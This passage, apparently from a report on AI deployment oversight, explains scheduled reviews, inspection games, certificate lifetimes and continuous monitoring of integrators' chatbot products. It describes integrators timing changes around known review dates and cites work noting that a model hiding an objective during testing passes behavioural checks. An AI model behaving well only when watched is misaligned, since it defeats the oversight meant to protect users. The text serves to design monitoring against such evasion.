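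## Re-reviewing on a schedule

A provider that re-reviews a product only after a material change depends on somebody noticing and reporting that change. Scheduled reviews can find changes that the integrator forgot to report, hid or never knew about, such as a shift toward younger users. But a change made the day after a review can go undetected until the next one, so the provider has to decide how long it can leave a product unchecked.

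With annual reviews, the provider of the study-help chatbot would discover in month 12 that the content filter had been off for about ten months and that children had used the chatbot without it for about seven. With quarterly reviews, it would discover the missing filter in month 3 and the use in schools in month 6. By then, children would have used the chatbot for about a month, with the filter back on.

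### The exposure between reviews

A simple model gives the average exposure. Suppose material changes occur at an average rate of *r* a year, with a change equally likely on any day regardless of what happened before. The provider reviews the product every *T* years, finds any change and has it corrected immediately.

After each review the product matches the approved configuration. The chance that no change has arrived by a time *t* later is e^(−*rt*), so the chance that the product is in a changed state is 1 − e^(−*rt*). The average of this chance between one review and the next is the share of time the product spends in a changed state:

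share of time changed = 1 − (1 − e^(−*rT*)) / (*rT*)

When *rT* is small, this is close to *rT*/2, because the probability of a change in an interval is about *rT*, and a change arrives on average halfway through and lasts for the rest of the interval.

For a product with an average of one material change a year, the formula gives these results:

| Time between reviews | Share of time changed | Days a year |
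|---|---|---|
| One year | 37% | 134 |
| Six months | 21% | 78 |
| Three months | 12% | 42 |
| One month | 4% | 15 |
| One week | 1% | 3.5 |

The approximation would give 50% for annual reviews, which is too high because it counts the same days twice when a second change follows the first. The exact figure is about 37%. If a provider had approved 1,000 such products and spread their annual reviews evenly over the year, about 370 of them would have changed materially since their last review on an average day.

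Nobody seems to have measured *r* for AI products, but a provider could estimate it from its own first round of reviews. If 39 of 100 products had changed materially after a year, *r* would be about 0.5, since 1 − e^(−0.5) is 39%.

### When a review misses a change

The model so far assumes a perfect reviewer. Suppose instead that each review finds a given change with probability *p*, independently of earlier reviews. The change waits about *T*/2 for the first review. It takes 1/*p* reviews on average to find it, which adds 1/*p* − 1 further intervals, so the mean delay is:

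*T*/2 + *T*(1/*p* − 1) = *T*(1/*p* − 1/2)

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example in which an auditor inspects 8 of an organisation's 20 controls and has an 80% chance of spotting a deficiency in any control inspected. The auditor therefore has a 32% chance of finding a particular deficient control in one audit, and about a 69% chance over three annual audits. By the formula above, the deficiency would last 2.6 years on average.

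Auditing twice a year would cut this to 1.3 years. Doubling the chance of detection to 64% while keeping the audits annual would cut it to about 1.1 years. Under this formula, doubling *p* always shortens the delay more than halving *T* does. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* similarly concludes that the length of the audit cycle matters less than the detection rate, and recommends automated checks and more inspections of the controls most likely to be deficient.

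Repeating a review helps only if each repeat could catch a change that earlier reviews missed. If the review form has no question about who the users are, reviews will miss the 13-year-olds however often the provider repeats them.

### Choosing the interval

More frequent reviews cost more but leave less exposure. If each review costs *c*, reviewing every *T* years costs *c*/*T* a year. If a product in a changed state causes losses at a rate of *L* a year, and *rT* is small, the expected loss is about *LrT*/2. The total is lowest when a slightly longer interval would save exactly as much on reviews as it would add in losses:

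*c*/*T*² = *rL*/2, so *T* = √(2*c*/(*rL*))

In an invented example, a review costs $2,000, a material change happens every two years on average (*r* = 0.5), and a changed product causes losses of $200,000 a year. The best interval between reviews is √(4,000/100,000) = 0.2 years, or 73 days. The table compares this interval with more conventional ones, using the exact formula for exposure.

| Time between reviews | Reviews, per year | Expected loss, per year | Total |
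|---|---|---|---|
| One year | $2,000 | $42,600 | $44,600 |
| Three months | $8,000 | $12,000 | $20,000 |
| 73 days | $10,000 | $9,700 | $19,700 |
| One month | $24,000 | $4,100 | $28,100 |

An approximate interval is enough. Quarterly reviews cost almost the same as reviews every 73 days, and an interval twice or half the best length raises the total cost by only about 25%. The square root also reduces the effect of a poor estimate, so a provider that underestimates *L* by a factor of four will set an interval only twice as long as it should be.

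This tolerance is useful because *L* is hard to estimate: it has to include a price for harmful answers to students, and the provider may not bear that cost. A provider that counted only a quarter of the loss, because students and schools bore the rest, would review every 146 days. A regulator or a cautious provider could set a limit on exposure instead of pricing harm. To keep exposure at 1% with *r* = 0.5, the provider would have to review about every 15 days.

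Engineers developed this method for equipment whose failures stay hidden until someone checks. At the RAND Corporation, Kamins (1960) calculated inspection intervals for military systems in *Determining Checkout Intervals for Systems Subject to Random Failures*. *Inspection policies* (Kaio and Osaki, 1988) describes the best-known model, by Barlow, Hunter and Proschan. In this model, a unit fails at a random time, and only an inspection can reveal the failure. Each inspection has a fixed cost, and the loss grows in proportion to the time before detection.

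Finding the exact schedule for that model takes trial and error, so Kaio and Osaki used an approximation. In the symbols used here, the best number of inspections a year is √(*rL*/(2*c*)), which is 1 divided by the interval above. Their formula also works when *r* varies over time. If material changes are four times as common in the months after launch, for example, the provider should review twice as often in those months. The study-help company made all three of its changes in the first five months, so equally spaced reviews would suit it poorly.

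Kaio and Osaki also allow for inspections that miss a failure, and their result contains the same factor, 1/*p* − 1/2. If the $2,000 review found only half of all changes, the best interval would fall from 73 days to 42.

The standard model makes further assumptions that fit equipment better than AI products. In *Maintenance Theory of Reliability*, checks and replacements take no time, and a check doesn't alter the failure rate. A review of an AI product may take weeks, and any problems the reviewer finds remain until the integrator fixes them. A review may also remind the integrator what its approval depends on, which would make later changes less likely. And a single figure for *L* doesn't account for how changes interact. For example, a missing filter does more harm once children are using the chatbot.

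*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends matching the frequency of checks to how quickly each element changes, with less frequent but deeper assessments of slow-moving elements such as a company's governance. Suppose a company makes four material changes a year to its prompt, each causing losses at a rate of $50,000 a year, and an automated prompt test costs $20. By the interval formula, the provider should run the test about every five days. If a change in the user base happens once in ten years but causes losses at a rate of $200,000 a year, and an audit of the users costs $2,000, the provider should run that audit about every five months.

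*The AI Evaluability Gap* (2026) likewise argues that the interval between reviews should depend on the measured rate at which evidence goes out of date, not on the calendar. Evidence about a simple classifier in a stable setting may stay valid much longer than evidence about an AI agent in a changing market. A system's surroundings can also change while the system stays the same, for example when new users arrive.

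### Integrators that comply only for the review

All these calculations assume that changes happen independently of the review dates, but an integrator that knows the dates can time its changes around them. Suppose the provider reviews the study-help company every 73 days, and the company deceives it by switching the filter on for the five review days each year and off for the other 360. The company passes every review, and its product is in a changed state 99% of the time, compared with the roughly 5% predicted by the exposure formula.

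Air-pollution monitoring in the United States gives some evidence of this behaviour. Under the Clean Air Act, some monitoring sites measure the air only once every six days, on dates the government publishes. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite data and found that air quality in monitored areas was significantly worse on the days between measurements. Pollution fell briefly on monitored days, especially when a city was at high risk of breaking the standard. Cities also issued more air-quality warnings on those days, which suggests that local governments helped coordinate the reductions.

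The EPA Office of Inspector General (2025), which audits the US Environmental Protection Agency, also examined monitoring sites that run on a predictable, intermittent schedule. According to Oil & Gas Watch, the office warned that pollution could be underreported. Soot levels rose by about 9% when monitors that run every third day were off, compared with 4% when daily monitors went down. Nearly 36% of the intermittently monitored sites had worse air on average when their monitors were off. That figure is hard to interpret alone, because some sites would look worse by chance. The inspector general did not accuse anyone at a particular site of acting in bad faith.

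Researchers study this problem with inspection games, mathematical models in which an inspector with limited resources tries to make another party follow a rule it would profit from breaking. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys their use in arms control, auditing and environmental protection. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) distinguishes these games from quality control, where faults occur at random and nobody tries to hide them. The inspector's main aim is to deter violations through the risk of early detection, so an inspection can be useful even if it finds nothing.

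Random dates restore that risk. Suppose the provider still inspects about five times a year, but decides at random each morning whether to inspect that day, with a 1 in 73 chance that it will. If the company switches off its filter for 30 days, it has a 34% chance of being inspected in that time. If it leaves the filter off for a year, the chance is over 99%. Knowing when the last inspection took place doesn't help the company predict the next.

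The provider can announce these probabilities without making the inspections less effective. If the filter costs $50 a day, the company saves $50 each day it leaves the filter off, but takes a 1 in 73 chance of a penalty. Cheating loses money on average if the penalty exceeds $3,650. If inspections find a missing filter only 32% of the time, the penalty has to exceed about $11,400. Losing access to the model would probably cost the company more than either amount, but the threat works only if the company believes the provider would carry it out. The threat also won't deter an honest manager who doesn't know that the approval depends on the filter.

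von Stengel (2016), in *Recursive inspection games*, analyses a game in which the inspector commits in advance to a random schedule with a limited number of inspections. The other party then obeys the rule as long as inspections remain. An integrator that knew the provider had used up its inspections for the year would no longer have this reason to comply, so the provider should keep some chance of an inspection open at all times.

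When integrators are honest, the provider takes longer on average to find changes with random inspections than with evenly spaced ones. If it inspects every 73 days, it finds an innocent change after 36.5 days on average. If it inspects with a 1 in 73 chance each day, the average is about 73 days, because some gaps between inspections are very long and a change is more likely to fall in a long gap than a short one. Choosing one random day in each 73-day period reduces the average to about 43 days, but an integrator inspected on day 10 then knows it won't be inspected again for the next 63 days.

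The provider can avoid that problem if the company doesn't know an inspection has happened. Avenhaus and Krieger distinguish inspections that the other party can observe, such as site visits, from those it can't, such as remote surveillance. A tester using an ordinary student account could carry out the second kind. The company could still defeat the inspection by recognising the tester, much as attackers defeated Dean and Hu's randomly timed file checks by watching for each check to start.

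The provider can also adjust the schedule according to what it finds. *A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring* (2026) defines several audit policies for a 12-round simulation. One audits only in round 5, another every third round, and a third in four rounds chosen at random. A fourth, suspicion-escalation, starts with audits in rounds 4 and 8, then audits every later round if it finds a large enough discrepancy. This saves effort on honest companies, but an integrator that knew the first two dates could behave well in those rounds and never trigger the extra audits.

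### The limit on one-off certification

A provider might hope to avoid further inspections by making the first review very thorough. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, proves that no test before approval can remove the risk from someone who behaves normally until the approval and then changes the system. In slightly simplified notation, the expected excess harm from such an adversary can be at least:

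*H*(*v* − *p*)(1 − *g*)

Here *H* is the number of uses after approval that nobody inspects, and *v* is the chance of harm in each use once the adversary has changed the system. *p*, which earlier meant a reviewer's chance of finding a change, is now the normal harm rate. The evaluator must approve an honest system with probability at least 1 − *g*, so *g* is the highest allowed chance of rejecting one.

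Until the approval, the adversary's system produces the same evidence as an honest one, so it passes just as often. Each later use then adds *v* − *p* to the expected harm. Singh assumes that the adversary knows when the system has passed and can still alter it afterwards, and that later events can't cancel the approval.

The study-help chatbot normally gave 1 harmful answer per 10,000 risky questions, and 1 per 1,000 without its filter. Suppose the provider approves at least 95% of honest products and students then ask 100,000 risky questions without any inspection. A company that waited for approval before switching off its filter could cause at least 100,000 × 0.0009 × 0.95, or about 86, more harmful answers.

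More test questions wouldn't reduce this figure, because the filter would be on for all of them. The provider could raise *g*, the share of honest companies it rejects, but even at 50% there would still be about 45 additional harmful answers. Reducing *H* is more promising, but splitting a year's approval into five shorter ones would barely help if the company could restore the filter for each renewal, since the uninspected uses across the five periods would add up to almost the same total. The provider needs inspections that the company can't predict, or a control that stays in place between reviews.

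The inequality describes the harm an adversary could cause under these conditions. It doesn't predict what a typical integrator will do, and a company that never changes its product causes no excess harm.

### Estimating how long an approval stays valid

When all products are re-reviewed at the same interval, one that barely passed waits as long as one that passed easily. Reviewers could instead base how long each approval lasts on its safety margin, the distance between the measured result and the limit.

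Google DeepMind uses such a margin when it tests its models for dangerous capabilities. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) cites the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card, which says the company sets an alert threshold for each dangerous level of capability. If a model stays below the threshold, the company assumes that models it develops before the next regular test won't reach the dangerous level either. The external reviewers point out that the developer will meanwhile be working to add many of the capabilities that could undermine its safety case. They recommend that reviewers ask why a safety case should stay valid for the stated time, and that the case explain what behaviour would invalidate it.

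In *Approved Too Late*, Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026) calculate how long each approval should last by dividing the safety margin by the average size of recent changes. They studied self-adaptive systems, which adjust their own settings while they run. A language model checks each proposed adjustment, but conditions may change before the system carries it out. Suppose a sensor network may lose at most 10% of its data packets and now loses 6%, which leaves a margin of 4 percentage points. If the loss rate has recently moved by about 0.5 points per step, an approval should last about eight steps.

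The researchers tested the method in five simulated control systems. They counted how many approvals that were correct when given had become wrong eight steps later.

| Simulated system | Expired approvals without the method | With the method |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor network | 24.0% | 0% |
| Simulator for managing cloud resources | 24.7% | 0% |
| Self-repairing online marketplace | 13.8% | 1.8% |
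| Object detection | 6.8% | 0% |
| Job dispatch | 3.4% | 0.6% |

Shraga and colleagues checked performance in the sensor network, because a rule that rejects nearly everything would also produce few expired approvals. The network's average score was −960 (higher is better) both with no limit on the age of approvals and with their method. A fixed time limit for every approval lowered it to −1,200, which suggests that a uniform expiry date can be needlessly strict.

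These results come from simulated control systems, not product deployments. The main experiment used correct verdicts from a reference program instead of a language model's verdicts, and the researchers checked performance in only one of the five systems. They describe the method as a proof of concept. It estimates how long an approval will last from the average size of recent changes, so a sudden large change can invalidate the approval sooner than estimated.

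That weakness matters for AI products. Suppose the provider of the study-help chatbot sets a limit of 20 harmful answers per 100,000 risky questions. The review finds 10, and the figure has recently moved by about 2 a month, so the estimated lifetime is five months. If the company then switches off its filter, the figure jumps to 100 in a day. The method is better suited to gradual drift. Suppose the provider could measure the share of users under 18 and set a limit of 5%. If the share was 1% and had been moving by half a percentage point a month, the provider could wait up to eight months before reviewing the users again, as long as no school signed up in the meantime.

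Shraga and colleagues also propose a "freshness contract", which doesn't depend on their formula. Under it, each approval would record what the checker examined and when, a rule for the approval's expiry or renewal, and a safe fallback for when it expires. An integrator's approval could include the same details.

### Expiry dates on website certificates

Website certificates show how an industry can shorten the life of its approvals. A browser uses a certificate to confirm that it has reached the real site for a domain name. Before issuing one, a certification authority checks that the applicant controls the domain. If the domain changes owners a week later, the former owner still has a valid certificate and might be able to impersonate the site.

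The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) set a timetable for reducing the longest permitted lifetime. The forum is a voluntary group of certification authorities and browser makers. Of the 30 certification authorities that took part, 25 voted for the change and 5 abstained. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla all voted in favour. *SC081v3 and the 47‑Day Certificate Era* (2025) gives the dates:

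| Date of issue | Longest lifetime |
|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days |
| From 15 March 2026 | 200 days |
| From 15 March 2027 | 100 days |
| From 15 March 2029 | 47 days |

The forum's first reason is that a certificate records a "point in time state of reality", which becomes less likely to match the facts over time. A shorter lifetime also limits the damage when an authority issues a certificate wrongly, and helps the industry replace a cryptographic method quickly if someone finds a weakness in it. If certificates become outdated at random times, cutting the lifetime from 398 days to 47 reduces the average time an outdated certificate stays valid from 199 days to about 24.

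Certification authorities can revoke a certificate before it expires, and in some circumstances must do so within 24 hours. The CA/Browser Forum considers revocation inadequate on its own. Someone has to notice the problem and revoke the certificate, and the browser then has to learn of the revocation from a service that may be slow or unavailable. Browsers enforce expiry dates themselves, which the forum describes as "incredibly reliable". An AI provider could copy this by ending the integrator's access automatically unless someone renews the approval. If the provider only reminds its reviewers, the old approval stays in force when a review is overdue.

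The timetable also limits the age of the evidence. Under the old rules, an authority could issue a 398-day certificate based on a domain check that was 398 days old, so the evidence could be more than two years old by the time the certificate expired. From March 2029, it can reuse a domain check for only 10 days, so the evidence can be at most 57 days old when the certificate expires. An AI provider could make the same mistake by renewing an approval every quarter on the basis of last year's tests, because its exposure depends on when somebody last examined the product.

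A 47-day cycle is practical for certificates because software can check who controls a domain and install the new certificate. The forum expects the shorter lifetimes to encourage more automation, and it gave the industry almost four years to prepare. Software could also repeat some parts of an onboarding review, such as a fixed set of test questions. Judging whether a chatbot suits its current users takes longer, and if the provider's reviewers fell behind, automatic expiry would shut down products that were still safe. A short extension or an approved fallback mode would reduce that risk.

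An approval can have an expiry date and still be reviewed after a change. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, requires evidence to be re-examined when its validity period ends or when something it depends on changes, whichever comes first. If the study-help company had a 73-day approval and reported that it was about to switch off its filter, the provider would review the change immediately. If the company didn't report it, the approval would still expire on day 73.

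## Monitoring a deployment continuously

A provider that inspects a product every 73 days has little evidence about it between inspections. With continuous monitoring, software gathers evidence about the running product every day or with every request, and alerts somebody when that evidence no longer fits the approval. OpenAI largely replaced its reviews with monitoring in 2022.

The term "continuous monitoring" comes from computer security. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines continuous monitoring of information security as maintaining ongoing awareness of security, vulnerabilities and threats to support decisions about risk. The checks can be periodic. According to a NIST bulletin (2011), organisations should assess their controls and risks "at a frequency sufficient to support risk-based security decisions". Different controls may need different frequencies,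 according to the NIST security control reproduced in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CA-7*. By this definition, a provider would be monitoring continuously if it checked an integrator's system prompt with every request and the integrator's customer list once a quarter. A yearly check of a content filter would not count if a missing filter could lead to serious harm within a week.

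Monitoring results also have to affect the approval. In NIST's guideline on continuous monitoring, Dempsey, Johnson and colleagues describe the purpose as "ongoing assurance" that security controls match the level of risk an organisation accepts, and the information to respond in time when they don't. One intended outcome of monitoring in NIST's *Risk Management Framework (RMF)* is "ongoing authorizations" based on the results, which remain in force only while the evidence supports them.

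Monitoring can't replace the onboarding review, because it mostly compares a product with a baseline that somebody has already judged acceptable. A reviewer can ask why a filter is there, read contracts with customers and decide which answers would harm the intended users. If the reviewer defined harm poorly, monitoring based on that definition could keep missing the harms it leaves out. But monitoring can show when a change began and how many conversations it has affected, which a one-day review can't.

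A provider can monitor a deployment in four ways:

| Method | Input | Test | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt comparison | The system prompt in every request | Does it match an approved version? | A list of unknown prompts and when each first appeared |
| Traffic classification | A sample of conversations | Do the topics or signs of users' ages differ from the baseline? | The share of conversations in each category |
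| Test questions | The live product's answers to prepared questions | Are the answers as safe as the approved version's? | A pass rate and a list of failures |
| Statistical comparison | Old and new answers to the same prompts | Could the same system have produced both sets? | A verdict on whether something has changed |

### Comparing the prompt in every request

The provider can compare prompt hashes as it would for binding, but let requests with unknown prompts through. A hash doesn't show what changed, so a useful alert would include the new prompt, the number of requests that have used it, and the words added and removed.

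That number helps separate experiments from launches. A developer trying out a new prompt may send 20 requests and then abandon it, while a live prompt soon accounts for most of the traffic. The provider could wait until an unknown prompt reaches, say, 1% of a day's requests before alerting a reviewer. But it would then miss a prompt that the integrator wrote for a small group of users, such as a single school.

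Somebody still has to decide whether the edit is material. A language model could screen the edit first by comparing it with the facts recorded in the approval, such as "the chatbot answers only study questions". Unlike the hash comparison, this step can pass a dangerous edit or flag a harmless one.

In its *Key Security Indicators* (2026), FedRAMP similarly expects cloud companies to log and monitor changes to their services, manage configurations automatically, and persistently review them for drift. An optional indicator covers software that automatically enforces the intended state, which is closer to binding than to monitoring.

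### Classifying samples of traffic

A change in who uses a product, or what for, may leave the prompt untouched. To look for one, the provider can run a classifier over a sample of conversations:

1. Soon after launch, the classifier assigns each sampled conversation a topic and notes any sign of the user's age.
2. The provider calculates the share of conversations in each category and keeps these figures as a baseline.
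3. Every week it classifies a new sample in the same way.
4. It investigates if a share has moved by more than chance would explain, or if many conversations fit none of the existing categories.

The baseline has to come from real traffic, which doesn't exist at the onboarding review. If the product has already drifted by the time the provider takes its first sample, later samples will look normal.

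Small samples are enough to find common new uses. If a new use makes up 1% of conversations, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one example. If it makes up 1 in 10,000, the provider would need to sample about 30,000 conversations for the same chance. The provider may therefore have to classify all the traffic to look for rare but dangerous uses.

A shift in topics is also weak evidence of drift. A study chatbot will probably receive more questions about stress before exams, even if its users and configuration stay the same. An update to the classifier can also shift the figures. The provider can rule that out by running the new classifier on an old sample, if it still has one.

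### Sending test questions to the live product

The provider can ask test questions in two ways. It can copy the prompt from a recent request and send the questions with it directly to the model on its own servers. This tests the current prompt and model without the integrator knowing, but skips everything on the integrator's side. Alternatively, a tester can open an ordinary account and ask the questions through the finished product, which also tests the integrator's filter and tools.

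When a tester uses the finished product, the provider can compare the answer its servers recorded with the answer the tester received. If a harmful answer arrives unaltered, the integrator's filter has failed to stop it. The provider doesn't need access to the integrator's computers for this comparison, but it should get permission for test accounts in the contract, because the product's terms may forbid them.

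Test questions are better for finding a breakdown than for confirming that harm is rare. If 100 risky questions produce no harmful answers, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the provider would need about 30,000 harmless answers in a row. At 100 questions a day, that would take 300 days, during which the product might change.

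Seth and Sankarapu (2026) examine a more basic limit in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*. Tests of this kind show only what a system does while it is being observed. A model that hides an objective during testing produces the same results as a model without that objective, so no number of good answers can show that the objective is absent. However, Seth and Sankarapu accept that behavioural tests are often adequate for narrow claims with moderate consequences. "The chatbot refuses to recommend fasting" is probably such a claim, at least for direct questions about fasting.

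They also call a safety claim "fragile" if an independent party can't reproduce the check under comparable conditions. This is a problem for a provider that keeps its test questions secret so that integrators can't prepare for them. The provider could give the questions to an outside auditor under a confidentiality agreement.

### Detecting changed output statistically

Test questions require somebody to decide what a good answer looks like. A statistical comparison avoids this by testing only whether the answers have changed. It can also help the integrator find out whether the provider has altered the model.

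Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, designed a test for customers who can see only a model's answers. A model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and usually chooses each one partly at random. Two different answers to the same prompt are therefore no evidence of a change, so the test compares whole sets of answers:

1. The customer collects answers to a fixed set of prompts from a reference, such as a published copy of the model or the same service a month earlier.
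2. It collects the same number of answers from the service it wants to check.
3. For each pair of answers to the same prompt, a program counts the positions at which both have the same token.
4. The program averages these counts for pairs within the old set, within the new set and between the two sets.
5. It calculates *D* = (average within the old set) + (average within the new set) − 2 × (average between the sets).

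If nothing has changed, an old answer and a new one should be as alike as two old ones, and *D* should be close to zero. Suppose two answers from the same set match at 12 of 50 positions on average, but an old and a new answer match at only 9. Then *D* = 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6.

To check whether chance could explain a *D* of 6, the program can shuffle the answers between the two sets many times and recalculate *D* each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles produce a *D* of 6 or more, the test reports a change. Gao and colleagues mostly drew fresh samples from the reference model instead, and found the same trends with shuffling. Either way, when nothing has changed, the test will still report a change about 5% of the time.

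The main experiments used sets of 25 prompts, each asking a model to continue a short Wikipedia passage in up to 50 tokens. Each version of the model gave an average of 10 answers per prompt, or 250 in total. The altered versions either stored the model's numbers less precisely or added a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that identifies text as machine-written. The test's median detection rate was 77.4%, but it detected the mildest loss of precision much less often.

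The method detected further training more than half the time, even when that training was a single pass through 1,000 examples of computer code and the test prompts were unrelated to code. It nearly always detected a switch to a different model, except between models in Meta's Llama family, which it told apart about three-quarters of the time.

Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that ran Llama models in summer 2024, at a cost of less than $1 per test. Eleven gave answers that differed statistically from those of the models Meta had published. With a 5% false-alarm rate, chance alone would have produced only one or two. Some services' answers were further from the published model's than an entirely different model's would have been.

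Passing this test is weaker evidence than failing it. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used it on three "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models. The test flagged one service's versions of GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 on two sets of questions. But the paper warns that a pass doesn't certify that a service runs the right model, because the test covers only the sampled answers.

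At 250 answers per test, checking 10,000 deployments every day would take 2.5 million answers a day. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) says third parties don't monitor most APIs because earlier methods are too expensive. It proposes a cheaper test based on the probabilities a model assigns to possible tokens. Using only a one-token prompt and the probabilities for a one-token reply, the test outperformed the other methods and detected a single step of further training. However, many services don't reveal these probabilities.

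Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, developed a cheap test that needs only the text of the answers. It relies on prompts for which two tokens are almost tied as the model's first choice. A model gives each token a score, and a setting called temperature controls how much randomness enters the choice. With two candidates, the chance of choosing token A is:

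1 / (1 + e^(−*d*/*T*))

Here *d* is A's lead in score and *T* is the temperature. In an exact tie, the chance of picking A is 50% at any temperature. Suppose an update gives A a lead of 0.01. At a temperature of 1, the chance rises only to 50.25%, which would take a huge number of samples to notice. At a temperature of 0.001, it rises to more than 99.99%, so a handful of samples would be enough to detect the change. A prompt with one clear favourite would produce the same token before and after the update.

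The program sends random inputs three times each at the lowest available temperature and keeps those that produce different first tokens. This took fewer than 1,500 requests for most of the commercial services that Chauvin and colleagues tested. The program then records how often each token appears, repeats the prompts later, and compares the results. Chauvin and colleagues report that, on a benchmark of small model changes, it was about as accurate as methods that use token probabilities, at about one-thirtieth the cost of the next-best method that uses only text. They also tried it on 131 live services offering 78 models.

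Such a sensitive test may raise alarms over changes that don't affect safety, since different graphics processors or a new version of the supporting software can also alter a model's output. Whoever runs the test must be able to set the temperature, which users of a finished chatbot normally can't do. The test therefore suits an integrator checking a provider's model better than a provider checking an integrator's product.

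A fault that affects only some requests is harder to detect. Chauvin and colleagues recount that in 2025, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone detected them, although at the peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Such a fault would be hard to detect with the test by Gao and colleagues, because *D* is proportional to the square of the affected share. If 16% of the answers came from the changed system, *D* would be only about 2.6% of its value after a complete switch, or 0.15 instead of 6 in the example above.

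Integrators also need permission to run such tests, and many providers' terms may not give it. Abraham and Bucknall note that Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's API access in July 2025 under a clause on competing products. According to press reports, benchmarking was among Anthropic's concerns. Abraham and Bucknall recommend legal protection for auditors and researchers who test models in good faith, explain their methods and notify the provider.

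### False alarms among thousands of deployments

When few deployments have changed, most of a test's alarms can be false even if it rarely flags an unchanged deployment. Suppose a provider tests 10,000 deployments every day, 5 have changed, and the test catches 4 of them. The table shows the results at different false-alarm rates.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms a day | Real changes caught | Share of alarms that are real |
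|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | About 500 | 4 | 0.8% |
| 1% | About 100 | 4 | 3.8% |
| 0.1% | About 10 | 4 | 29% |
| 0.01% | About 1 | 4 | 80% |

At a rate of 1%, reviewers would have to investigate about 26 alarms for each real change, and might well start to ignore them. An integrator that changed nothing would still get three or four false alarms a year.

The table assumes that the test catches 4 of the 5 changes at every rate, but a stricter threshold on the same data would miss more of them, so the provider would have to collect more answers. It can limit the extra work by repeating the test only for the 104 or so deployments that raised an alarm. If the two results are independent, an unchanged deployment has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing both. A changed deployment has a 64% chance (0.8 × 0.8), so the provider would catch about 3 of the 5 that day. With daily testing, detecting a change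 would take 1.6 days on average instead of 1.25.

Results from repeated samples are often not independent. If exam season has changed the topics students ask about, a second sample from the same week will show the same shift. A different method, such as checking whether the prompt also changed around that time, would be more informative.

### FedRAMP's automated and manual checks

FedRAMP combines frequent automated checks with slower manual ones. Its *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026) sets the intervals for these checks, some required and others only recommended. Companies must follow the rules from 7 December 2026, with a grace period until 7 March 2027. The intervals depend on a service's certification class. According to Mondaq's *Leveling Up What to Know About the New FedRAMP Incident Response Procedures*, class A is for pilots, and classes B, C and D correspond to low, moderate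 and high security levels.

The first column of intervals below applies to services on FedRAMP's newer, more automated "20x" path. The other two columns give recommended intervals for vulnerability checks on both paths.

| Class | Automated validation of systems | Systems likely to drift | Systems unlikely to drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Every month (recommended) | Every 3 months | Every 6 months |
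| B | Every 7 days (required) | Every month | Every 6 months |
| C | Every 3 days (required) | Every 14 days | Every month |
| D | No interval given | Every 7 days | Every month |

The older "Rev5" path requires monthly automated validation, but only recommends it for Class B. At least every three months, companies must validate whatever software can't check, such as whether staff follow a procedure.

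FedRAMP also requires companies to treat a failure of the monitoring process as a vulnerability. This rule is useful for AI providers because a crashed monitoring program raises no alarms, and reviewers may assume that nothing is wrong. Under FedRAMP, an out-of-date statement in a company's record of its security decisions is also a vulnerability that the company must fix.

Outside assessors examine the monitoring itself. The pilot rules in FedRAMP's *Persistent Validation and Assessment* required them to check whether the automated and human processes worked and covered the whole service. They could not rely on screenshots or other static output, except to judge the process that produced it. The 2026 rules in FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) make a yearly independent assessment optional for Class A.

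An AI provider could divide the work similarly, checking prompts and test answers automatically every few days and each integrator's customers and procedures every quarter. But FedRAMP's cloud companies monitor systems they run themselves, while an AI provider has to monitor products that run partly on other companies' computers, so it can automate fewer of the checks.

### Privacy and data that the provider doesn't keep

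Traffic classification processes what users write, which in a study chatbot may include their health or family problems. Ansari points out that monitoring individual queries affects users' privacy in a way that monitoring model training does not, and that the law on such monitoring is less developed than the technology. The provider can reduce the intrusion by storing only the classifier's labels and reporting totals for large groups. But somebody may have to read conversations to investigate an alarm, so a high false-alarm rate also exposes more innocent users' messages.

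Some customers' contracts forbid the provider from keeping prompts and answers. The provider may still be able to compare hashes and classify conversations while it processes them, then save only the results. But reviewers then can't read the conversations that triggered an alarm, and the provider can't run an improved classifier on old traffic. Some contracts may not allow the provider to store even a hash or label. Test questions avoid most of these problems, because the tester wrote them and can keep the answers.

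### Monitoring the study-help chatbot

In week 3, prompt comparison would flag the study-help company's new system prompt at the first request. The provider could immediately run its test questions with both prompts to see whether the new one allowed more harmful answers. But students would keep using the new prompt until somebody acted, which would be all weekend if the company launched it on a Friday evening and no reviewer looked at the alert before Monday.

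The provider could not tell from its own traffic that the company had switched off its filter in month 2. A statistical comparison of the finished product's answers would probably miss the change too. In the invented figures used earlier, the model gives a harmful answer to only 1 in 1,000 risky questions, so a sample of 250 answers would usually include no harmful answers for the filter to block.

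A tester with a student account could detect the missing filter if the provider chose the questions well. Ordinary risky questions would produce a harmful answer only about once in 1,000 attempts, but the provider could use questions that it knows often lead this model to give harmful answers. A working filter stops 9 in 10 of those answers, so it would let three out of three through only about 1 time in 1,000, assuming that its errors were independent. With a weekly test, the provider would probably learn of the missing filter within days, unless the company recognised the tester.

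The 13-year-olds who arrive in month 5 are harder to detect because the provider has to infer their age from what they write. Suppose that its classifier flags 60% of children's conversations as probably a child's, and wrongly flags 1% of adults' conversations. The result depends on how much of the traffic comes from children:

| Share of conversations with children | Share flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
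|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0% | 0% |
| 1% | 1.6% | 38% |
| 20% | 12.8% | 94% |

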